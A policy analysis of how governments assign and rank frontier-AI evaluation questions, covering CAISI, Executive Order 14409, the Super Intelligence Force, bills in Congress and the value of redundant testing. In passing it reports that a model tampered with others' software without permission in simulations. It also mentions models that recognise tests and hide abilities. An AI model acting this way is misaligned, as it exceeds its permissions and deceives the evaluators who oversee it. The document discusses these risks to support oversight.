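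CAISI kept part of its role. Lutnick's instructions still give it the lead on open tests, and Executive Order 14409 deals with cyber testing separately. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the centre went on evaluating models internally after the memorandum. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, which may divide the secret tests in detail, but officials without clearance couldn't use it to find out where to send a question.

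### Questions without an owner

Departments are usually responsible for a kind of harm, such as disease or bank failure, or a kind of culprit, such as criminals or foreign armies. An AI system acting outside human control doesn't fit either category well, because nobody has to intend the harm and it could occur in a hospital, a bank or the developer's own offices. For example, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes tampered with other people's software without permission in simulations. A cyber agency could say this is outside its remit because no attacker was involved, and a trade ministry could say the same because it deals with exports.

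Memorandum 25 handled the question of "system autonomy" best, because it made the Commerce Department responsible for assessing it. CAISI's first tests had to cover autonomous malicious behaviour and whether a model could automate the building of other dangerous models, another question that no department would naturally claim. The weakness was in the classified work, where the NSA and the Energy Department had tasks for cyber and nuclear risks but no agency had one for autonomy.

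Agencies can raise questions about autonomy in TRAINS, but no member is obliged to answer them. NIST's list of the taskforce's subjects ends with "and more", which leaves room for autonomy but doesn't put anyone in charge of it. Lutnick's instructions made the question harder to justify. Their examples of "demonstrable risks" don't include autonomy, and an agency might reasonably wonder whether a loss of control that has not yet happened is demonstrable. CAISI could argue that simulations demonstrate it well enough, but it would not have to make a similar case for testing chemical weapons risks. The instructions do mention covert behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems.

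The Action Plan treated control mainly as a research problem. It recommended a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, to advance methods for understanding and controlling AI. The programme could eventually produce better tests, but the recommendation does not assign anyone to examine the next model before release. Memorandum 11 treats control as a quality the government wants in the AI it uses. It requires agencies to prioritise research on "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. An agency following this definition would check its own AI systems, but a commercial model that no national security agency wants to buy could go unchecked.

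Other questions have been left out in a similar way. Memorandum 25 directed CAISI to test, where appropriate, for discrimination and for risks to privacy and free expression, and to advise developers on models that people use to harass or impersonate others. Lutnick's list includes none of these. A government may decide that such subjects don't belong in a security evaluation, but it should then say who will look at them, or record that nobody will.

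The simplest remedy is to give one evaluator every question that no other agency is responsible for, including questions about dangers that span several subjects. In the United States, CAISI is the natural choice because it already has agreements with the developers and chairs the taskforce. The objection is that a small agency would end up with all the questions nobody else took and handle them badly. That is a reason to fund it and let it refuse some requests openly and in writing, so that the government at least knows which questions remain unanswered.

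### The case for deliberate overlap

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued against removing all overlap by pairing each subject with its own agency. His article opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought public administration should learn from airliners, which are reliable because they have more parts than they strictly need.

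Landau relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts by adding spares. In the passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, Landau wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". If each part fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, two parts both fail 9% of the time and three all fail 2.7% of the time. Each extra part adds the same cost and cuts the chance of total failure by 70%.

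Another of Landau's arguments matters more for a young field like AI evaluation. He recommended following several competing strategies at once when nobody knows which is best, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). He warned that an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect its errors. A government with one cyber evaluator has this problem, because if the evaluator wrongly reports that a model is harmless, there is no second report to reveal the mistake before an attack does.

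American agencies have long used overlap in this way. Government Executive's *Results Act can eliminate duplication, GAO says* (1997) reported that the Energy Department had spread research among its national laboratories to ensure quality. Memorandum 25 created a similar overlap in cyber testing. CAISI and the NSA could examine the same model with different information, so one might catch what the other missed.

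### How much a second test adds

Suppose that each of two evaluators misses a danger 30% of the time when it is there, and that the government acts if either one finds it. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. This is the promising case that Landau described. But two evaluators often make the same mistakes, and the *correlation* between their errors, which here runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), measures how often. For two evaluators with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

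*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

| Correlation between errors | Both miss the danger | Share of the first evaluator's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | None |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second test lowers the miss rate by only half as much as it would if the tests were independent. Adding more evaluators may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 can arise, for example, when evaluators succeed or fail together in half of all cases and work independently in the other half. Their shared failures alone then produce a miss rate of 15%. A third evaluator reduces the overall miss rate from 19.5% to about 16.4%, and even a hundred evaluators can't bring it below 15%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical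 archive, states the general rule that redundancy can't reduce the chance of failure below the chance of a failure that all the parts share.

Two teams of AI evaluators can fail in the same way for many reasons. They may use the same simulated network, the same software for running the model, or the same spending limit, which may end both tests before the model succeeds. A model that recognises it is being tested and hides an ability may also mislead both teams. The second team should therefore change something important, such as the method, the information or the version of the model, and write its conclusions before it reads the other team's. Repeating an identical test helps expose a clerical error or a run of bad luck, but it also repeats any flaw in the method.

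Overlap can also produce false alarms. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error, which for an evaluator are flagging a harmless model and missing a dangerous one. If each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, a government that acts on either alarm will be wrong about nearly 10% of them. If it waits for both evaluators to agree, it will miss 51% of dangerous models, far more than with one evaluator. A second test therefore reduces misses only if officials will act when just one evaluator finds something.

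### When a second test is worth its cost

The finance ministry can compare the price of a second test with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new model can reach the payment server often enough to matter, and warning the banks in time would then save $20 million. A second evaluator with independent errors would raise the chance of catching the danger by 21 percentage points, so it would save 0.2 × 0.21 × $20 million = $840,000 on average. If the two evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average saving would be $420,000, and with a correlation of 0.8 it would be $168,000.

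If the second test costs $300,000, the ministry should buy it in the first two cases but not in the third. The middle case is closer to break-even once false alarms are counted. If a needless warning costs $2 million and the second evaluator's false alarms are independent of the first's, those false alarms cost about $76,000 on average, which reduces the test's benefit to $344,000. These figures are invented, and a real ministry would know them only roughly, but they illustrate how much the decision depends on whether the second evaluator works differently from the first.

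Besides the money, the ministry should count the days of model access and the staff that the second test would take from other departments. It should also ask what the first evaluator could do with the same money. If $300,000 would cut the first evaluator's miss rate from 30% to 15%, improving the first test would be better than adding a second one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. If nobody is testing whether the model acts outside human control, a first test of that question may be worth more than a second test of a bank.

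These sums support a second test where a miss would be disastrous. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, recommended finding the failures that could destroy a whole programme and adding redundancy there, as Boeing did when it gave the 747 three inertial navigation systems. They accepted that beyond some point, more spending on reliability is not worthwhile. An AI model's ability to help with pathogens or with attacks on the power grid would usually justify a second, different test before release, if the result can arrive in time to change the decision. Its ability to help with ordinary scam emails usually would not, because police and banks can respond after release and a short delay does little harm.

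## Who decides what is asked

A ministry can decide by itself whether a second test is worthwhile, but when two ministries want the same testers, someone else has to choose between them. Suppose a developer lends a government its new model for 30 days. The finance ministry wants its 90 runs against the simulated bank, while the interior ministry wants the same specialists to find out how criminals could get past the model's safeguards. Both have filled in the one-page form properly, but the evaluator has time for only one request, and neither minister can give the other an order.

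The *central body* is the office that deals with such conflicts. It collects requirements from the whole government, merges duplicates, ranks the rest and approves the final list. A government can put it in at least five places, and the choice affects which minister is likely to give way.

### Five places for the central body

| Design | Who can settle a dispute between departments | What it tends to neglect |
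|---|---|---|
| Technical centre in a civilian department | Its director, on test methods; only ministers, on whose question comes first | Questions that need secret information or are hard to measure |
| Security agency | Its director, within the agency's own field | Fraud, health, and harm to consumers or civil rights |
| Office of the president or prime minister | The president or prime minister, or an official who speaks for them | Slow, technical questions that are not in the news |
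| Committee of equals | Nobody, unless the chair has a casting vote or members can appeal to someone senior | Questions that no member owns, and departments without a seat |
| Independent body set up by law | Its board, within the limits of the law | Urgent decisions, and secrets that departments prefer to keep |

The best reason to let a technical centre such as CAISI draw up the list of questions is that the people who run tests know which questions a test can answer. Its director might notice that the finance ministry's tests of a model with safeguards on would also show the interior ministry where those safeguards fail, and so run one test instead of two. But if the requests do conflict, the head of a small unit can't tell a cabinet minister to wait.

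CAISI has had trouble controlling even its own affairs. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November it had no permanent leader. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article, cites two former officials who said CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect it to make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judged it more influential across its government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. A technical centre's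 influence may therefore depend partly on who its leaders can reach in government.

A security agency such as the NSA knows what foreign hackers are attempting, and its staff can read secret results. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory government reviews of powerful models, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But a security agency will probably rank requests by its own mission. It might favour the finance ministry simply because a gang inside a payment system looks more like a national threat than thousands of small frauds do. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA also breaks into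 foreign networks, so it may have reasons to keep quiet about a software flaw that a bank would want to repair.

Only an office close to the president or prime minister can make a defence ministry give up its place in the queue. It can also do so in an afternoon, which matters when evaluators have the model for only 30 days. The danger is that the decision will favour whoever spoke to the president last. In Transformer's account of the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms that suited the industry better. Such an office may also close when the president who created it leaves.

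In a committee of equals, each member knows which decision its question is meant to inform, and agencies lend staff more willingly to a plan they helped write. TRAINS is the closest to this among the American arrangements. However, the easiest way for equals to agree is to give everyone a share, and a share of a test may be worthless. If seven departments divided the finance ministry's 90 runs, each would get about 13. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would have about a 25% chance of failing all 13, so none of the seven could rule out that success rate with much confidence.

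An independent body would have the protection that CAISI lacked in 2026. If the law fixed its director's term and its right to publish, no minister could easily remove the director or hold back a report. The United States has no such body for AI, though several politicians want one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and a proposal by Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed for an independent AI safety agency. But ministers may not confide in a body they can't direct, so it could deliver a sound test result too late for a decision it hadn't been told about.

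These weaknesses make a mixed arrangement attractive. A technical centre could collect and draft the requirements, and one named official close to the president or prime minister could settle, in writing and within a day or two, any dispute the departments can't resolve themselves. Most requests would never reach that official, which would limit the influence of politics. The American order of June 2026 set out a different arrangement.

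### Executive Order 14409, section 3

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3, which covers the release of frontier models, splits authority among many officials.

The order gives the work to three officials together: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through CISA's director. They had 60 days, until 1 August. The text names no chair and sets out no procedure for resolving disagreements among the three. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the order's tasks with the lead agency first, but it lists the voluntary framework for developers twice, once with the NSA in the lead and once with the Treasury. If Congress's own researchers couldn't identify a single lead agency, a department with a question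 would have had trouble doing so too.

The same sentence requires the three to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The three are free to reject their advice. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has a say only through this consultation. An earlier draft had the three consult NIST's director directly, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and the signed version added the Commerce Secretary. Other agencies take part "as appropriate", so health and energy officials have no guaranteed say.

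Paragraph (a) requires the three to develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process that assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers. The paragraph neither mentions nor forbids sharing them with other departments.

The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model has crossed it, or both. The order also gives a different list of people to consult here, as the table shows.

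| Official | Designing the benchmarks and the framework | The determination |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | One of the three in charge | No stated role |
| Secretary of War, through the NSA's director | One of the three in charge | NSA's director decides |
| Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA's director | One of the three in charge | CISA's director advises |
| White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director | Advises | National Cyber Director advises |
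| President's science and technology assistant | Advises | Advises |
| Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director | Advises | No stated role |
| Others | Any agency, as appropriate | Other War Department representatives, as appropriate |

The Treasury therefore helps build the scale but has no formal say in where the NSA sets the threshold. If the Treasury believed a model should be covered when one in ten of its attacks on a bank succeeds, it would have to persuade the NSA informally.

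The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at teaching a novice to grow a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. Health officials could still ask CAISI to examine it under CAISI's own agreements with developers, but section 3 would give them no access to it. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would partly close this gap. MeriTalk reported that the bill would make NSA reviews compulsory before release and extend them to cover whether a model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Reviews would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. However, the bill would leave the NSA, a signals intelligence agency, in charge of questions about pathogens, and it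 would need biologists from elsewhere to answer them.

Under the voluntary framework in paragraph (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before release to these partners, so the government may have more time before the public release.

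The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have allowed 90 days. BGR reports that some people in the industry had wanted 14, and that Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The finance ministry's bank test would run from 6 May to 5 June, taking up the entire 30 days. The ministry could have used 90 days to follow up a surprising result or repeat some runs with human defenders, but would have had to start with a smaller question if it had only 14.

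Section 3 also doesn't say who decides what the government should find out about the models, which is the point that matters most to a requesting department. It gives the NSA's director the power to decide only which models the government should see. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", and the text doesn't say which agency tests first, who may add a question or who drops one when time runs out. The three officials may have settled this in the framework itself, which the administration has kept secret.

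Under paragraph (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, and the Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable show how much the government can still do under other laws. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Paragraph (c) also weakens any department that wants to add a question late, because the developer can decline to help.

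### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objects that the order lets one official both set the standard and apply it. Nobody with the right expertise outside the process could catch a mistake. For example, the NSA might set a spending limit per attempt that is too low to reveal what a model can do. The model would then fall below the threshold, and only the office that chose the limit would be in a position to question the result.

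The NSA's double role has two advantages. An agency that knows what real attackers can do is well placed to draw the line, and a single decision-maker is quick and consistent. The NSA's work could be checked without losing either advantage. The federation would leave the final decision with federal agencies whose staff have clearances, but it wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from the *federally funded research and development centres*, research organisations that work for a sponsoring agency over many years. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers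 whose models they would assess.

The federation also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what a company does. A hospital network or a water company could then tell whether it qualifies for early access.

The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources. It considers this manageable because the centres it names already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Those are better reasons to discount the expense than the delay. If an assessor took ten of the 30 days, the departments would lose a third of their time for asking questions. The assessors should therefore check the benchmarks and the threshold before a model arrives, and afterwards examine only results close to the threshold.

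The assessors would also be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose them and already pays them. They may also share the NSA's assumptions, and a second opinion is much less useful when it repeats the errors of the first. The Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are centres of the same kind, would be more independent of the NSA. But even a perfect assessor would only confirm that the cyber line is in the right place, and health officials would still have no way to add a question about pathogens.

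### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a body with a wider remit, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal effort on AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition regulator); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

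Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Hindustan Times. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. None of the four leaders comes from a department responsible for health, energy or trade.

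According to the Hindustan Times, which cites other media reports, the charter covers hacking, banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biological threats and the water supply. The force is to work with agencies such as the Pentagon and the Justice Department to recommend better ways to respond to new threats. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Within 120 days it must give the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

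Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Members also agreed to commission a separate report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last of these at least makes someone responsible for studying AI that acts outside human control, which is otherwise no one's job. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and other problems. New laws and rules were not on the agenda.

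The force is designed as a committee attached to the president's office and chaired by an intelligence chief. That gives it the authority that TRAINS lacks, because members who can't agree can take their dispute to Wiles or the president. Its subjects are also broad enough to include the pathogens and water systems that Executive Order 14409 leaves out. But under its reported charter the force makes recommendations, and no published account describes a power to order a test or to rank or refuse requests. If the finance and interior ministries in the example took their dispute to such a body, they would reach people senior enough to settle it. Those people would, however, have no agreed form for comparing the requests and, because CISA is not on the force, less advice on what utilities and hospitals need.

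Democrats have other complaints. Representative Lori Trahan said the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, the Hindustan Times reported, and Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's criticism applies to any office that depends on the president alone.

The force's work since October has concerned the companies more than the departments. On 3 December its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies promised to have internal model safety teams and external auditors in place by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review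 their compliance with the accord by the same date. The companies will presumably write the auditors' instructions. A department that wants an auditor to investigate a question has only a few weeks to get it included, and there is no published procedure for doing so.

According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department announced an internal task force on 5 November to coordinate its work on AI and serve as its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. If prosecutors and investigators want to know different things about the same model, they can now combine their questions before anyone outside the department sees them. Other departments could set up similar task forces without waiting for the February report.

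### What Congress could change

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop points out. The executive branch created it and can rename, redirect or close it. Two proposals from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would give it a legal basis.

The narrower of the two proposals is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The other, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a much larger discussion draft that Rep. Lori Trahan co-wrote. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out its main provisions.

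| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Inside NIST, with an optional study of moving it | In the Commerce Department but outside NIST |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Developers' duties | None; testing by voluntary agreement | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to CAISI and hire an auditor that CAISI has licensed |
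| Link to other departments | A place in White House discussions of AI policy; reports straight to the National Security Council | Meetings twice a year; help for agencies that run their own evaluations |
| Duration | Ends five years after it becomes law | No end date in the summary for CAISI |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would do more for CAISI's standing inside government. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send findings to the National Security Council without first persuading the Commerce Secretary. CAISI could run both classified and unclassified evaluations, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It would also have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries and the intelligence agencies. But the bill gives the director no power to choose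 between their requests, so someone else would still have to settle disputes between them. Nor does it oblige anyone to reply to a finding.

Two of its clauses would affect how departments write requirements. The first would require CAISI to publish its own definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days. This could include models with dangerous biological abilities, which the NSA's definition of a "covered frontier model" does not. Officials would have two lists with almost the same name, one public and one based on a secret threshold, and a model could be on one but not the other. The second clause would bar any government from using information from a developer to regulate the developer's related activity. A ministry that wants a test to help it write a new rule should therefore first check whether it could use the evidence.

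The larger draft would change CAISI's relations with developers more, by making it something close to a regulator that licenses auditors and reads incident reports. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so CAISI would have a clear reason to ask about this. But the extra duties could crowd out other departments' questions if staff spend their time supervising auditors.

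The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the bill's limit of 15 specially hired technical experts. The bill only authorises the money, which Congress would have to provide later. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker, lists no action after the committee's vote.

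The Great American AI Act has not advanced as a whole. Transformer reported that its plan to override state laws on AI development had lost it the support of most Democrats, so its sponsors began to take it forward in pieces. One piece is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the licensed auditors but makes an under secretary responsible for licensing them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would carry it out. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. A private auditor's warning would thus have a set route to a decision,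 which CAISI's findings lack today. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, Crowell & Moring reported, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before it adjourns will lapse on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump will still be able to veto legislation. Congress also has to decide which committees will handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have tried to protect their jurisdictions by lobbying against a special AI panel.

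## Ranking requests when time and staff are short

The central body, whichever office it is, will receive more requests than its testers can carry out. Intelligence services have faced the same shortage for decades, because ministers always want to know more about foreign governments than spies and analysts can find out. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a formal system for ranking requests for intelligence. The American armed forces had a similar system for new weapons, but the Pentagon decided in 2025 to abolish it after long-standing complaints that it was slow.

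### How the United States ranks intelligence questions

President George W. Bush ordered the National Intelligence Priorities Framework in February 2003. NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article for the agency's staff, describes a matrix that links subjects to particular places or organisations. For example, one cell might pair nuclear proliferation with a single country. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence, because officials use it to decide what to collect and where to put resources.

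The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, which John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, signed on 7 January 2021. Three groups submit their priorities: cabinet secretaries whose departments need intelligence, the heads of the intelligence agencies, and managers who oversee a subject or a method of collection across several agencies. For each topic, a senior specialist called the Intelligence Topic Expert judges between the competing submissions and recommends priorities to the director. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier, and the director approves the list.

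The director can also settle most conflicts over which agency collects what. The current director, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, but its reported charter gives him no such power over AI testing.

The directive mentions "routine" reviews but sets no schedule for ranking. It requires the director to report to the president every year on how well the agencies have responded. When a new problem emerges between reviews, a manager can propose and justify a change, but only the director can make it. Managers are also supposed to suggest subjects that deserve less attention. AI testing needs the same practice, because if subjects are only ever added to the list, testers will soon be unable to use it to decide what to do first.

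Agencies label their collection requirements with common codes and keep their finished reports in one library, so the director's staff can check whether agencies are producing reports on high priorities. A central body for AI testing could do the same with little effort by numbering every requirement and putting that number on every related test plan and result.

### The British yearly round

Britain ranks its intelligence questions once a year. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees the intelligence agencies, described an earlier version of the system in its 2016–17 report. Cabinet Office officials ran the process from January to April, and the National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, agreed the plan in May or June. The plan sorted countries, regions and organisations into high, medium and low priority.

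The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Iran* (2025) describes the later version, called Intelligence Outcomes Prioritisation. For each major security challenge, a group of senior officials starts from the policy outcomes the government wants, works out what intelligence it needs to achieve them, and ranks those needs in a plan. A Joint Prioritisation Committee then compares the groups' plans. Its chairs, who are the deputy national security adviser, the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and a senior Foreign Office official, recommend to the National Security Council how SIS (MI6) and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, should divide their effort over the coming year. MI5 is not part of this process and sets its own tasks.

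Before the committee decides, analysts assess how much of each answer could come from published, diplomatic, academic or business sources. This shows where the government needs secret intelligence. AI evaluators could make the same check before they start work on a request. The developer's published tests, or an earlier test of a similar model, might tell the finance ministry enough to make its decision.

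An official who needs more effort midway through the year can bid for it. If the need looks likely to last, it has to compete in the next annual round. The 2016–17 version also had a steering group that met every quarter, and the agencies changed some of their priorities mid-year.

The system has not always given the agencies good instructions. The parliamentary committee found four overlapping strategies that affected work on Iran, and nobody could tell it which of the main two took precedence. It complained that "fire-fighting" had crowded out longer-term thinking. One requirement about Iran entered the plan only in 2022, and the committee thought it should have had priority earlier. The chief of SIS, however, said he had clear priorities after the National Security Council cut eight campaigns to four. A ranking process can't make up for ministers who haven't decided what they want, and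 AI testers would have the same problem if the cabinet disagreed about whether biology or hacking mattered more.

Officials also struggled to measure results. In 2017 the acting chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee accepted that counting intelligence reports was too simplistic, because quality matters as well as volume. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is similarly limited, because it measures the centre's activity but not how many decisions it has informed.

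### A warning from the Pentagon

In 2003 the Defense Department introduced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, to decide which new capabilities the armed forces needed most. The Army, for example, would submit a document describing something its troops couldn't yet do. Review boards examined it, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, could then validate the need as genuine.

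GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that the Pentagon took up to ten months on average to validate a proposal. GAO also found a more basic fault. The Pentagon had approved virtually every proposal since 2003 and had no analytical method for deciding which needs mattered most. Approved proposals then faced another wait, as the remaining cost of major weapons programmes had grown from about four times annual funding in 2000 to almost six times in 2007.

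GAO traced part of the problem to a shortage of staff on the boards that were supposed to rank proposals. The individual services kept most of the analysts, so they were much better prepared than the boards. The services also sponsored almost 70% of the proposals GAO reviewed, with little involvement from the combatant commands, which run military operations.

In 2012 the Pentagon tried to repair the system by limiting reviews to 15 days for urgent needs and 31 days for needs that might arise in an expected operation. But in 2021 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no reliable data on how long its reviews of capability documents took.

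On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ended JCIDS in a memo that Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) reported. Bertuca (2025), in *Pentagon kills JCIDS in sweeping reform*, described the old system as "long criticized as slow and bureaucratic". The August memo also created a board to connect requirements with money and a reserve fund, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. An official memorandum of 7 November with the same title as the August one, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), gives the detailed orders:

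- The council stops validating the services' own documents as far as the law allows, and each service decides its own requirements.
- The council instead ranks the armed forces' main shared problems every year.
- A new board, which the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead together, takes problems from the top of that list and recommends money for them. It can also recommend ending a programme.
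- Budget officials hold back part of the budget as a Joint Acceleration Reserve, starting with the 2027 financial year.
- Where the law still requires a joint review, the staff must finish within 15 days, after a single round of comments.

The replacement took effect on 15 January 2026. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of briefing slides, lists "productive adversarial debate" among the new process's features, in contrast to the old process's search for consensus.

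These changes address the faults GAO found in 2008, because the council now has to rank problems and its ranking influences spending. But they also return power to the services, whose dominance was one of GAO's complaints. An official from one of the services told Breaking Defense that the remaining question was whether the Pentagon was "moving faster in the right direction". Speeding up one stage can also shift the delay to another. In June 2026 GAO found that the push to field weapons quickly risked outpacing the independent office that tests them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A government that made it easier to request AI tests without hiring more testers would have the same problem.

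### What carries over to AI testing

The British and American intelligence systems both have someone above the requesting departments who can compare their claims. AI testing needs such a person too, and the Pentagon's experience shows that this person must control a resource. For AI, the scarcest resource is usually skilled testers' time. If a central body approves requests without assigning testers' time to them, departments will expect answers that nobody has been given time to produce.

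The intelligence timetable is too slow for testing AI models. Intelligence officers can still study a country next year, but American testers may have a new model for only 30 days. Even the Pentagon's 15-day review would use half of that time, and its 31-day review would end after the testers had lost access. The central body should therefore rank requirements before a model arrives, perhaps every quarter, and then allow a day or two to adjust the order once the developer has described the model.

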